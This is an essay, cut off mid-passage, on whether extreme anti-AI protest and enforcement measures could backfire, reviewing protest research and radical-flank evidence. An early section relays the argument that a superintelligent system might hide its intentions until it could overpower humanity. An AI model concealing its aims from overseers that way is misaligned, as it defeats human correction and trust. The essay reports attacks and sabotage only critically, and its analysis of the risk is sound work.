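# How Extreme Measures Against AI Development Could Backfire on the AI Safety Cause

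## What an extreme measure is and what it means for one to backfire

AI safety is the field, and increasingly the political movement, that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. People in it disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are and what to do about them. Most do research, advise governments or lobby for rules on the companies that build the most capable systems. A smaller number want development of these systems to stop altogether, by international treaty if possible, and a few people have blocked office doors, gone on hunger strike or damaged property in protest. All of this is meant to make an AI catastrophe less likely, but drastic measures could make one more likely even if the people taking them are right about the danger.

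### Why some people think everything is at stake

The fear concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at practically every mental task. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the starkest version of the argument. He explained in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that engineers write a fairly short program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until an AI system behaves well enough, rather than designing the system part by part. Nobody can tell from the numbers why the system behaves as it does. Controls that work on weak systems may fail on much stronger ones. Engineers normally find such failures by trial and error, but a system able to overpower humanity might hide its intentions until it no longer needed to, leaving engineers no chance to try again.

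People who build AI have said similar things. Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* cited that line after Altman asked others to tone down their rhetoric. The argument also has many critics. A Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares, judged the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions.

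Even a small change in the probability of catastrophe looks enormously important under one influential way of counting. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, under which anyone acting for the impartial good should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Existential catastrophe includes human extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. With about eight billion people alive, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation, before counting future generations. Including them makes the figure so large that almost nothing else can outweigh it. A person who reasons this way may conclude that a drastic step is worth nearly any sacrifice, even if it has only a slight chance of working.

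Maxipok works best if the future will be either very good or nearly worthless, with little in between, because then the only thing worth changing is the chance of a good outcome. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) argues that this assumption is probably false, since how good a surviving civilization is could vary widely depending on who holds power and which values become permanent. That is an objection to maxipok's goal, but even someone who fully accepts the goal has to know whether a given step makes a good outcome more or less likely.

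### Demands and tactics

An extreme measure is a demand or tactic against AI development that most of the public or most policymakers would now regard as drastic. Demands (what a group asks for) and tactics (what it does to get it) have separate scales of extremity.

The mildest demands are for binding rules, such as a legal duty on AI companies to disclose what they are building. A July 2026 plan by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, includes forced transparency, but Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan that goes much further and would delay superintelligence to 2040. A moratorium, which halts some or all work on the most capable systems for a fixed or open-ended period, is a stronger demand. Demonstrators at OpenAI's headquarters in October 2026 wanted something close to this. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) reports that they were part of a nationwide protest for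 a freeze on rapid AI development and that they also asked Congress for more thoughtful regulation.

A shutdown treaty backed by force is at the far end of the range. MIRI has drafted one with fifteen articles and the United States and China as the first parties, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the main terms. The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than ten times that. Anyone who owned more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to move the hardware into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 and are roughly what a rich university lab has. Article XII permits trade restrictions, visa bans and appeals to the UN Security Council against a state or group that tries to build superintelligence anyway. As a last resort,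 it permits narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that the political will for its draft treaty does not yet exist, and governments are nowhere near signing. That makes the treaty extreme today, though under our definition this could change. MIRI argues that the will to adopt a policy often appears suddenly, and sketches a path that begins with a modest step, a joint American and Chinese promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

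The mildest tactic is lobbying. AI safety advocates have historically worked behind the scenes, which Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls an "inside game". Marches are more confrontational. In July 2026, hundreds of people gathered at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and walked to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, *Photos*, 2026). Next come hunger strikes, and then blockades. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes one in which three members of the group Stop AI blocked OpenAI's doors. Police also arrested demonstrators at Anthropic's headquarters the day the company went public in November 2026 (Pho, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, 2026). Sabotage is rarer. In a September case, intruders wrecked a laboratory and left graffiti urging people to burn data centers (Wilkins, *Protestors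 Ransack AI Lab*, 2026). The most extreme tactic is violence against people, such as the attempted firebombing of Altman's home in April 2026 (Goldman, *Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026), which the Future of Life Institute condemned the same day in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026).

Very few people who fear extinction come close to taking the more extreme measures. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, notes the gap between how urgent advocates think the problem is and how open they are to drastic measures.

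How extreme a group's demands are is a poor guide to how extreme its tactics are. MIRI asks for military enforcement but pursues it by publishing reports. Elliot Callender, who went on hunger strike outside Anthropic in November 2026, listed eight conditions and offered to stop if any one of them was met. Judging by TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026), the most modest was a warning from the company that AI might kill everyone, and company heads have said nearly as much unprompted. When the public recoils from a group, it helps to know whether the demand or the tactic put people off, because the remedy differs.

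### Force under law and force by individuals

Yudkowsky proposed in a 2023 article for *TIME* that governments enforce an AI treaty with airstrikes. He distinguishes such lawful force from an individual's attack, such as firebombing a private house, by its predictability. Lawful force comes from a few known sources that announce their rules in advance, so anyone can avoid it by complying. Citizens who pay their taxes, for example, know that nobody will shoot them over taxes. An individual attacker offers no such assurance, and most people feel the difference at once. Opponents of AI regulation nevertheless sometimes treat a call for airstrikes under a treaty as a call for individual violence.

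The line is clearer inside a working state than between states. A government that never signed the treaty could still face an attack under it for breaking rules that other countries wrote. It could avoid the attack only if it understood and believed the threat. Yudkowsky himself gives the examples of Hitler in 1939 and Saddam Hussein in 1990, who on one historical reading both invaded a neighbor partly because they misread how other powers would respond. He takes this as a reason to state the threat as bluntly as possible, but a skeptic could as easily take it as a reason to doubt that the force would stay unused.

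The two kinds of force also differ in when and how they have their effects. A call for lawful force has effects now, through voters' and officials' reactions to the words, and may have them even if no government ever adopts the policy, whereas violence has its effects through the act itself.

### What counts as backfiring

A measure backfires when it makes its own goal less likely than if nobody had tried it. Here, that goal is rules or restraint good enough to prevent an AI catastrophe, whatever the immediate demand. A hunger striker who wins no concession has failed to get the immediate demand met, but the strike has backfired only if it made adequate rules or restraint less likely.

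Whether a measure has backfired depends on how the result compares with what would have happened without it, which is often different from how things stood before. Suppose the chance of a good AI law would have risen from 20% to 40% over two years without blockades, but rose only to 35% with them. The blockades lowered the chance by five points, even though the activists will see a gain of 15.

A measure can also do harm without backfiring. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists fourteen ways in which a pause in AI development, or the push for one, could have bad effects. These include a recession and a temporary pause becoming a permanent ban, which would deny everyone the medical advances that superintelligence might bring. The paper considers the interests of people now alive, some 170,000 of whom die every day, so it makes sense to count delay as a harm there. But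 some campaigners want a permanent ban and would see it as a success, whatever harm it did.

Leave out the pure costs and five harmful channels remain, most of which appear in some form on Bostrom's list:

- Discredit sets in when people dismiss the warnings because of who gives them, or because the predicted disaster has not come.
- Polarization makes views on AI rules follow party loyalty, so that a law needs one party to win outright.
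- Racing and secrecy follow if talk of a halt leads companies or governments to hurry, or to move the work out of sight.
- Securitization is the presentation and acceptance of AI as a threat to survival, which hands it to military and intelligence agencies outside normal politics.
- Repression is the answer of police, courts and companies when it falls on peaceful advocates as well as on the people who broke the law.

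Two channels run the other way:

- Attention rises, and politicians find it harder to ignore the issue.
- The Overton window, the range of policies a politician can support without looking extreme, grows wider.

Bostrom allows that a campaign that misses its main aim could still help in this way. For instance, governments and donors might put more money into safety research as a more acceptable alternative to pausing. The paper calls the routes to backfire "many and quite plausible" but doesn't assign them probabilities. A long list of possible harms is a reason to estimate the net effect, but it can't replace that estimate, because the two helpful channels could in principle outweigh all five harmful ones.

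### A worked example

The numbers that follow are invented. A group is considering a blockade campaign. The campaign would add 1 percentage point to the chance that the country adopts adequate AI rules, by drawing attention to the issue. It also carries a 10% risk of a backlash, and the backlash would take 15 points off that chance. The expected change is

1 − (0.10 × 15) = 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 percentage points.

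The campaign helps a little without causing a backlash nine times out of ten, but its expected effect is still negative. Activists might run several such campaigns, see each one do some good, and conclude that the warnings about backlash were too cautious. The result depends heavily on the risk of backlash, which nobody knows well. At a 5% risk the campaign comes out 0.25 points ahead on average, and it breaks even at a risk of one in fifteen, a little under 7%.

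If adequate rules would save 1,000 lives, a measure that lowers the odds of getting them by half a percentage point leads to an expected loss of five lives. If the rules would save eight billion, the same drop leads to an expected loss of 40 million. Higher stakes make such a measure worse, so "the whole future depends on this" doesn't justify it.

The same point falls out of the formula that MacAskill and Assadi use to split the value of an action into two parts:

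change in expected value = (P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

P_x is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if someone takes action x, and P_b is the probability if they do nothing special. K_x and K_b are how good the future would be in each case, provided that catastrophe does not happen. Under maxipok, only the first part matters, (P_x − P_b)K_b, which is the value gained or lost by changing the probability of catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi give an example where this goes wrong, a strong world government that cuts the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero but makes the future 5% worse through authoritarian control. The lower risk adds 1% of the future's value and the authoritarian control removes 5%, yet the government is still the right choice under maxipok. When a measure backfires, P_x is lower than P_b, so the first part is negative and a larger K_b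 only makes the loss larger, which means the measure is wrong under maxipok, applied correctly.

High stakes can justify other kinds of sacrifice, such as money, a career or months in jail, provided that the step improves the odds.

Pessimism, unlike high stakes, can change the sign of the expected effect. Suppose the group thinks the chance of adequate rules is only 3%. A backlash that would otherwise remove 15 points can then remove only 3. The campaign now offers a 90% chance of ending at 4% and a 10% chance of ending at zero, which averages 3.6% and so beats the original 3%. This may explain much of the disagreement between moderate and radical advocates, because people who think ordinary politics is slowly working see far more to lose from a backlash than people who think it has already failed. If the pessimists gamble, they also put the other group's chances at risk, so it matters whether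 their pessimism is justified.

Yudkowsky argues that individual violence would do more harm than good however desperate the situation, because it would achieve next to nothing and still frighten the public. He reasons that a ban on superintelligence has to hold everywhere, since a system built in Iceland would be as deadly as one built next door. If the head of one AI lab tried to close it, the owners would appoint someone else, and if one company collapsed, its rivals would buy the chips. Stopping 5% of AI research would delay the outcome slightly at most, not save 5% of the people. This argument is strong against lone attacks but weaker against blockades and hunger strikes, whose organizers mostly hope to change what governments do rather than stop the research themselves.

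### Why the sign is hard to observe

Real cases don't come with known probabilities as the worked example did, and three obstacles make them hard to estimate afterwards.

No one can rerun events without a protest to find out whether the protest helped or backfired. Between July and November 2026, a march, a rally, arrests and a hunger strike took place outside AI companies' offices in San Francisco. If Congress passes a strict AI law in 2027, campaigners will credit the protests and critics will say it passed in spite of them.

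The effects also arrive late, and the early ones can be misleading. Two items on Bostrom's list are examples. In one, campaigners win a pause too soon, the public decides it was pointless, and people refuse a second pause when it would have mattered. The campaign would have looked like a success when the pause began. In the other, calls for a pause go unheeded and no catastrophe follows, so people stop listening to those who gave the warning, perhaps years after they gave it.

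The third obstacle is the most serious because more data does not remove it. The conditions that lead a movement to turn radical can also affect whether it succeeds. Some movements turn radical because they are losing, after petitions and hearings have failed and only the most desperate members remain. Defeat then follows the radical tactics, though the tactics did not cause it. Others turn radical because they are winning, when a surge of public interest brings in thousands of recruits, some of them bolder than the existing members. Victory then follows, and the tactics get credit for a success that was already coming. A historian who compared radical movements with moderate ones could find either pattern, or a mixture that averages out to no difference, whatever effect the tactics had.

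Randomized experiments partly solve this problem. A researcher can show one random group of people a report of a blockade and another a report of a peaceful march, then ask both what they think of the cause. Because the groups are random, any difference in their answers must come from the tactic or from sampling noise. But these studies measure opinions, usually within minutes of reading the report, and not whether the tactic makes the law the protesters want more or less likely to pass.

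## Does disruptive protest cost a cause public support?

Researchers have run many experiments of this kind, and the results appear to contradict each other because the experiments measured different things. A protest can change how much attention an issue gets, what people think of the protesters, whether they support the policy the protesters want, and how they vote or what legislators pass. These can change independently. Someone stuck behind a blockade might think about the issue for the first time in months and dislike the protesters, but still hold the same view of the policy and vote for the same party.

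### The activist's dilemma

In the best-known study, *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020), more extreme protest lowered support for the movement in all six experiments and for the cause itself in five. The study defined extreme protest as protest that observers see as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. The experiments covered causes including animal rights, Black Lives Matter and opposition to abortion and to Donald Trump, and tactics including blocking highways and vandalizing property. They had 3,399 participants in total, according to *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (Dolan, 2020).

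One experiment used an invented animal rights group called Free the Vulnerable. In an early version of the paper, support for the group averaged 3.07 among people who read that it had marched peacefully, 2.60 among those who read about unlawful acts such as a break-in at an animal testing facility, and 2.62 among those who read a still more extreme version of the story. In this one test, unlawful acts reduced support for the group, but more extreme acts did not reduce it further.

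The psychologists also asked why support fell. Observers who saw an action as immoral felt less emotional connection to the protesters, identified with them less, and so supported them less. This explanation is less certain than the drop itself, because participants gave all their answers in one sitting and the psychologists didn't test each step separately. Even people who already sympathized with a movement became less supportive of it. After reading about extreme anti-Trump protests, participants became more willing to support Trump, so the backlash extended to the cause as well as the protesters.

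This creates a dilemma, because the same actions bring publicity that a small group can hardly get any other way. If the losses of support were as general as these six experiments suggest, AI campaigners would have a strong reason to avoid blocking roads and doorways. Later research on climate protest has found more mixed results.

### Attention

*The Paradox of Climate Protest* (University of Copenhagen, 2025) describes an experiment by Clara Vandeweerdt, a political scientist at the university. She gave one group a news article about a disruptive protest, either a motorway blockade in Denmark or the interruption of a televised snooker match in Britain, and gave a control group nothing to read. Those who read an article were 10 to 19 percent more likely than the control group to name climate change as a major issue for society.

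Some of that is unsurprising, since people who have just read about a climate protest are already thinking about climate. The experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasts until the next day, let alone until an election. Evidence from outside the laboratory points the same way, but it is harder to separate the effect of protest from that of other events. Climate Emergency Fund, which funds climate protest, cites polls from before and after Extinction Rebellion blocked parts of London in April 2019 in its *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* (2026). The share of Britons who named the environment among the country's top three issues rose from 17% to 29%. The blockades can't be credited with the whole rise, because Greta Thunberg was also in London that month and the BBC broadcast a David Attenborough documentary on climate change.

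Brehm and Gruhl (2024) used a better design, comparing Germans who happened to be interviewed just before a climate protest with Germans interviewed just after one, 24,535 people in all. Concern about climate change was 1.2 percentage points higher after the protests, and it did not measurably fall in any part of the population. For comparison, Climate Emergency Fund notes that heat waves and dry spells raised concern by 0.5 to 0.8%. The study covered both ordinary marches and civil disobedience, so it doesn't isolate the effect of disruption.

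A protest's effect seems to depend partly on how well known the issue already is. Awareness of climate change was already very high, and Just Stop Oil, a British group that blocked roads and threw soup at a painting, did little to raise it. But few people had thought about new oil and gas licences before, and according to *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (2026), the group made them a more prominent issue, which politicians had to address in public.

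### Disliking the protesters, keeping the policy

The climate studies mostly agree with Feinberg and colleagues about how disruption affects opinion of the protesters. *Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025) reports a clear test from Germany in June 2023, when the group Last Generation was regularly gluing its members to roads. Each of the 1,698 participants read one of three versions of the same news story, in which protesters gathered in a park beside the transport ministry, blocked the street next to it, or blocked the street and met violence from angry drivers. On a scale from 1 to 11, participants rated the protesters' actions 8.0 on average for the park gathering, 5.9 for the blockade and 5.6 for the blockade with violence.

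Support for the protesters' demands was about the same in all three groups, as were feelings toward other climate activists and the likelihood of voting for each major party. The participants were volunteers, two-thirds were men, and as a group they were more left-leaning than the country, but the pattern also held among right-leaning voters and regular car users. A French experiment with 8,001 people and the work of Simpson, Willer and Feinberg address more directly whether moderate groups gain or lose from a radical one.

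*How Confrontational Protest Shapes Public Opinion* (Saldivia Gonzatti et al., 2026), a second German project, reached a similar result using two surveys and two survey experiments. Peaceful demonstrations raised sympathy for the movement relative to a control group, while blockades and attacks on art reduced it. Nearly all the loss came from left-leaning people. Sympathy among right-leaning people was already low and didn't change. Support for climate policy didn't change either.

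*The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (Anthropocene, 2025) describes two studies by Jarren Nylund and colleagues, one of 178 Australian psychology students and another of 511 people in the UK chosen to match the country politically. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or a blockade with spray paint, at either a fossil fuel company's headquarters or a shop. In both studies, they judged the blockaders more immoral and supported them less. But in the British study, which asked more detailed questions, people who read about the blockade also became more concerned about climate change than those who read about the rally, and more inclined to act on it.

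Among these studies, only Vandeweerdt's experiment found that disruptive protest reduced support for the protesters' position on policy. Danes who read about activists blocking a road in protest at new motorways became slightly more favorable to the motorways. Their general concern about climate change and their willingness to act on it did not change. Vandeweerdt thinks the gain in attention was much bigger than this loss of support.

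Vandeweerdt's result may not conflict with the German ones as much as it seems to. Joly and colleagues had about 566 people in each group. A comparison of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation and will often miss anything smaller, so a study that found "no significant change" could easily have missed a "small backlash". The researchers also asked about different things. Vandeweerdt found a loss of support for the activists' specific demand, and people can turn against one road-building demand while remaining as worried about the climate as ever.

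Disruptive protest has hurt public support for some causes more than it has for climate. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* found that disruptive animal rights protests made people less sympathetic to animals in the short term and less willing to support changes in how society treats them, a result much closer to the original dilemma. Nylund suggests that climate may be unusual because so many people already accept that it is urgent and can tell the activists apart from the wider cause.

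### Votes and laws

An unpopular movement can still succeed if the law it wants is passed. But the evidence on how protest affects votes and laws is mostly about peaceful marches, and much of it is correlational.

The strongest studies compare places where it rained on the day of a protest with places where it stayed dry. Rain keeps people away from a protest but has no other obvious connection with how their county votes a year later, so it varies turnout roughly at random. Madestam and colleagues (2013) used this method to study the Tea Party rallies of April 15, 2009, against taxes and government spending. Where it rained that day, the Republican vote share at the next congressional election was about 1.5 percentage points lower than where it stayed dry. They repeated the calculation for rain on 627 other dates, and almost none showed so large an effect. The method can fail, however. When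 other researchers applied it to the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, rain a month before the protests began predicted the election results nearly as well as rain during them.

Climate Emergency Fund cites a study in which the German Greens gained 2.16% in 2021 in districts that had seen Fridays for Future school strikes, and another in which each additional environmental protest covered by the *New York Times* between 1960 and 1998 was associated with a 1.2% higher likelihood of environmental legislation. Both findings could arise because places and years with more protest were already greener. *The effects of turnout at major climate protests on politically-interested bystanders* (Schieferdecker, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) reports two field experiments on how Germans respond to learning how many thousands of people turned out. They thought the movement more effective, but their attitudes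 and voting intentions did not change.

There is little evidence on disruption in particular. Social Change Lab, a British research group that has received money from Climate Emergency Fund, analyzed polls in the UK, Sweden and Germany and concluded that disruptive climate actions can move voters toward pro-climate parties. A study of Congress during the Vietnam War by McAdam and Su (2002), which Climate Emergency Fund also cites, found that large demonstrations led to more votes on the war but did not make those votes more favorable to peace. Disruptive protests, which often involved violence or property damage, were associated with more votes for peace but a slower pace of voting.

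A movement can also win a law without public support. Young and Thomas-Walters (2024) argue in *What the climate movement's debate about disruption gets wrong* that whether a tactic disrupts decision-makers matters more than how bystanders feel about it. A strike that closes a port can succeed even if it is unpopular. This is a reasonable objection to judging protest by opinion surveys, though it applies only to groups that can cause such disruption.

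### Violence

Orazani and colleagues (2021) pooled 16 studies, 14 of them experiments, on how outsiders respond to nonviolent and violent movements. They measured effects in Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Nonviolent action raised support by d = 0.25, which made the average participant more supportive than about 60% of the comparison group. For violent action, d was −0.04, too close to zero to count as an effect. This evidence suggests that a violent movement misses out on the support it could have gained through nonviolence but doesn't clearly lose the support it already has.

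*Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow's study of Black-led protest in the 1960s, found a larger loss of support. Wasow used rainfall in April 1968 to estimate the effect of the riots that followed Martin Luther King's assassination. He estimated that violent protest cut the Democratic share of the white vote that November by about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.5 points, so the true figure could be as low as 1 or as high as 10. Richard Nixon narrowly won that election on a promise of law and order. Wasow also found that nonviolent protest was associated with Democratic gains, but this finding relied only on comparisons between matched counties, and the marches may have taken place where opinion was already shifting.

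In contrast to the first two results, Eric Shuman and colleagues (2022) found that exposure to a mixture of peaceful and violent Black Lives Matter protests in 2020 was associated with more support for the movement's policy goals among conservatives living in fairly liberal areas. Overall, that year's protests were overwhelmingly peaceful.

These studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Shuman, Goldenberg and colleagues (2024), in *When Are Social Protests Effective?*, recommend asking which action, audience and outcome a study covers. Orazani's figures average the opinions of outsiders across many movements. Wasow studied how white Americans voted after riots in more than a hundred cities. The 2022 study covers the policy views of one resistant group, and a person can concede a policy to restore calm but still vote against the party that seems to tolerate disorder.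 Shuman and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that peaceful protest mobilizes people who are already sympathetic, whereas disruption can push resistant people to accept a change in policy.

That last finding is weak evidence that violence helps a cause. It applies to one subgroup, is only a correlation, and comes from a mass movement whose peaceful majority was widely visible. None of the three studies covers anything like an attack in which someone from a movement most people have never heard of throws a firebomb at an executive's house.

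### Do reactions to invented stories predict anything?

Advocates of disruption commonly object that laboratory experiments don't reflect how people encounter real protests. Subjects read one invented story once and answer questions immediately, whereas a real campaign reaches people over weeks through several outlets, whose slant affects the response. Climate Emergency Fund emphasizes this objection and quotes a concession by Feinberg and colleagues that their controlled settings removed "much of the real-world context" behind activists' choices and observers' reactions. The fund has an interest in the answer, but the criticism is fair. The fund prefers studies that observe real protests, but cause and effect are hard to establish in those studies.

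James Ozden, who founded Social Change Lab and once worked with Extinction Rebellion, argues in *Feinberg et al., 2020* that experiments expose equal numbers of people to the peaceful march and the blockade, whereas in reality the march may get no coverage at all. Suppose, hypothetically, that a march wins over 2 in every 100 people who hear of it and reaches one million, while a blockade wins over 1 in 100 and reaches five million. The blockade would look half as effective in the experiment but gain 50,000 supporters, compared with 20,000 for the march.

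The argument works only if the blockade wins people over at all. If it repels 1 in 100, the wider coverage turns 50,000 people away from the cause. The relevant comparison is therefore between a blockade and no news, but many experiments, including the one by Joly and colleagues, compare a blockade with a peaceful protest.

Vandeweerdt has since helped to run a trial that meets several of these objections. In the preliminary results, which Vandeweerdt, in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, reports with a collaborator, the researchers collected every mainstream British news article about disruptive environmental protest over two years. They drew 100 at random, favoring those that more people were likely to have read. Then they compared 2,573 people who had just read one of the articles with 649 who had not:

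| Outcome | Without an article | Change after reading one |
|---|---|---|
| Names the environment as a top problem | 13% | +13 points |
| Supports three environmental policies, on average | 47% | +3 points |
| Agrees with "I see myself as an environmentalist" | 54% | −5 points |

Concern about climate change and intentions to act did not change measurably. The gain in policy support is the opposite of what Vandeweerdt found for the Danish motorways, perhaps because the three policies here were general, such as phasing out new petrol cars, rather than the demands of the activists in the article. The researchers lean toward calling the activism beneficial overall. They asked twelve colleagues whether the rise in policy support or the fall in identity mattered more. Six said policy support, one said identity and five thought it too uncertain to say.

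Even this trial measured people's reactions minutes after they read a single article. Some evidence suggests that such reactions fade. In 2023, Animal Rising disrupted the Grand National, Britain's best-known horse race. *The impact of protest*, in The Ecologist, reports a follow-up by Social Change Lab that found the initial backlash was temporary. This gives some support to critics of the laboratory work, but if hostility fades within a few months, attention probably does too, unless the protesters return.

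### From climate to AI

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on how the public reacts to AI protest. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a site for charitable projects, Social Change Lab wrote that there was "virtually no empirical research" on how to mobilize people around AI governance. Its proposed experiments would compare messages, for example by testing whether talk of job losses or of extinction makes people more likely to sign a petition. They would not compare tactics such as marches and blockades. Any forecast about AI protest therefore has to rely on evidence from other causes, usually climate.

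The public's existing views give some reason for optimism about disruptive protest. In an October 2026 poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026), 57% of Americans called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, while about two-thirds opposed building new data centers. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. A cause that much of the public already favors has little need to persuade and a lot to gain from attention, which disruption seems best at providing.

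But agreement on AI is newer than agreement on climate, and may be easier to weaken. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, started from the observation that AI has not yet become a strongly polarizing issue. Saldivia Gonzatti and colleagues found that blockades didn't change right-leaning Germans' support for climate protesters, because it was already low. If views on AI don't yet follow party lines, AI protesters may have support to lose on both the left and the right. Joly and colleagues also warn that one news story may have been too weak to change participants' existing images of climate protest. Most people have no such image of AI protesters, so the first few stories could have a larger effect, whether good or bad.

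The movement's small size makes this worse. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, said on a podcast that its protests are often very small because people who understand the issue "tend to not like protesting", Transformer reported. A few people can still attract coverage, as Last Generation showed, but small numbers make it harder for the public to separate a group from its cause. A Briton annoyed by Just Stop Oil can think of other climate advocates, such as Greenpeace, a Green member of Parliament or a relative on a school strike, while the three people blocking OpenAI's doors may be the only AI safety advocates a viewer has ever seen.

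A reputation for disruption can also affect how people remember peaceful protests. In the German study, 23% of those who read about the peaceful gathering in the park later said the activists had blocked a street. The researchers suspect these readers had come to expect blockades from climate activists. If an AI group became known for blockades, some of the public might remember its later marches as blockades too.

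AI protesters usually target company offices, which inconveniences fewer bystanders than blocking a road, but the public may not judge them more favorably for it. Contrary to their expectations, Nylund and colleagues found that participants judged protests at a fossil fuel company's headquarters no more favorably than protests at a shop. Nylund guesses that people saw the company's staff as ordinary workers. Blocking a lobby would also put little of the pressure on decision makers that Young and Thomas-Walters have in mind, since the staff can work from home and the computers are elsewhere.

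The biggest difference may be the complexity of the demands. A treaty that caps the computing power of training runs can't be summed up on a banner the way "No new motorways" can. If AI follows the climate pattern, a blockade would leave people at least as worried about AI as before but reduce support for the protesters' specific demand. A campaigner who wants some kind of binding regulation could accept that. It would be worse for those who believe that only a halt will do, because they need support for that specific demand.

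Animal rights activism may be a better comparison than climate activism for activists who want to halt AI development. Most people say they care about animals, just as most Americans now say AI is bad for society, but animal rights activists ask people to give up something they use every day. A halt to AI development would let people keep their existing chatbots, but they would forgo better ones and any medicines those might help find. No one has yet tested whether the public would respond to that demand more as it does to calls for cleaner energy or to calls to stop eating meat.

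## Does a radical wing help or hurt the moderates?

Most people who work on AI safety will never block a door or call for airstrikes, but those who do may change how the public sees the rest. This is called the radical flank effect, in which a movement's radical wing raises or lowers support for its moderates. Herbert Haines, the sociologist who first studied it systematically, notes in *Radical Flank Effects* that outside audiences decide which groups count as radical, based on how legitimate they find each group's aims, words and tactics. A group can therefore come to be seen as moderate without changing anything, once a bolder group appears.

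### Contrast and guilt by association

A radical group may increase support for moderates by making them look more reasonable by comparison, which is called the contrast effect. For example, someone who reads about a group that throws stones at oil company employees' cars may then see a group that holds marches as mild. Most people think of themselves as reasonable, so they feel closer to a group that looks reasonable, and they tend to support groups they feel close to.

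In guilt by association, a reader of the same two news stories sees both groups as "climate activists". Dislike of the stone throwers spreads to the marchers, who now look more extreme than they would have alone, so the reader feels further from them and supports them less. The same person can have both reactions, in which case a survey measures only the difference between them.

Radicals can also affect moderates without changing anyone's opinion of them. *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (Chenoweth and Schock, 2015) cites earlier research on American unions in the early twentieth century, whose demands for collective bargaining and an eight-hour day became negotiable only after more radical socialist labor groups had mobilized. On this account, radicals create a crisis and the authorities end it by giving the moderates some of what they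 want. The authorities can instead crack down on everyone, which may frighten off the moderates' members.

### Donations to civil rights groups

Haines developed the idea in a 1984 article and a 1988 book on the American civil rights movement. Many people believed that Black radicals had provoked a white backlash that hurt the mainstream organizations, and he tested this by looking at funding. He ranked seven organizations from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, and collected figures on their income from outside sources such as foundations, churches, unions and government between 1952 and 1970. Moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957, and the whole movement's rose sharply in the 1960s. After 1965 the two most radical groups received less. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped increase the moderates' funding.

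The data are poor. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, Morgan's (1990) review of the book, points out that 46 percent of the income figures were estimated or missing. The seven organizations also did not include the Black Panthers or the Black Muslims, whose growing appeal was supposed to have made moderates more acceptable.

Even with perfect data, donations might have risen for other reasons, such as the marches themselves. Jenkins and Eckert (1986) found that protest grew first and outside money followed, according to *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of University of Wisconsin lecture slides. Donors favored the moderate groups, and they gave less after 1973, when disruption had died down. This pattern fits Haines's explanation, but it would also appear if donors simply gave to whatever cause was in the news.

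Money is also only a means to a movement's goals, and Chenoweth and Schock object that Haines treated it as a sign of success. Wasow found that riots in the same decade reduced the white vote for Democrats. Moderate organizations could therefore have grown richer while voters turned against the politicians most likely to help them. The sociologist William Gamson studied a random selection of 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945 and found that groups were no more likely to succeed if a more militant one was pursuing the same interests.

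### Separating tactics from demands

Radical groups usually combine drastic demands with drastic tactics, so historical cases can't show which of them affects the moderates. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, separated demands from tactics in two online experiments with 2,772 Americans.

In the first experiment, 1,116 people, split evenly between Republicans, Democrats and independents, read about two animal rights groups. The first group had either a moderate agenda (better conditions on factory farms) or a radical one (a complete end to the human use of animals). Its tactics were also either moderate (marches and teach-ins) or radical (blocking traffic, pouring blood and entrails over meat trucks and in some cases advocating violence against farmers), which made four versions in all. Everyone then read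 the same description of a second group, People Against Cruelty to Animals, which held peaceful demonstrations. Any difference in support for the second group therefore had to come from what people had read about the first.

The second experiment, with 1,656 people, used climate groups. The radical agenda was to end all fossil fuels within a year, while the moderate one was to phase them out for cars and heating over fifteen years. The radical tactics were damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones and bottles at employees' cars.

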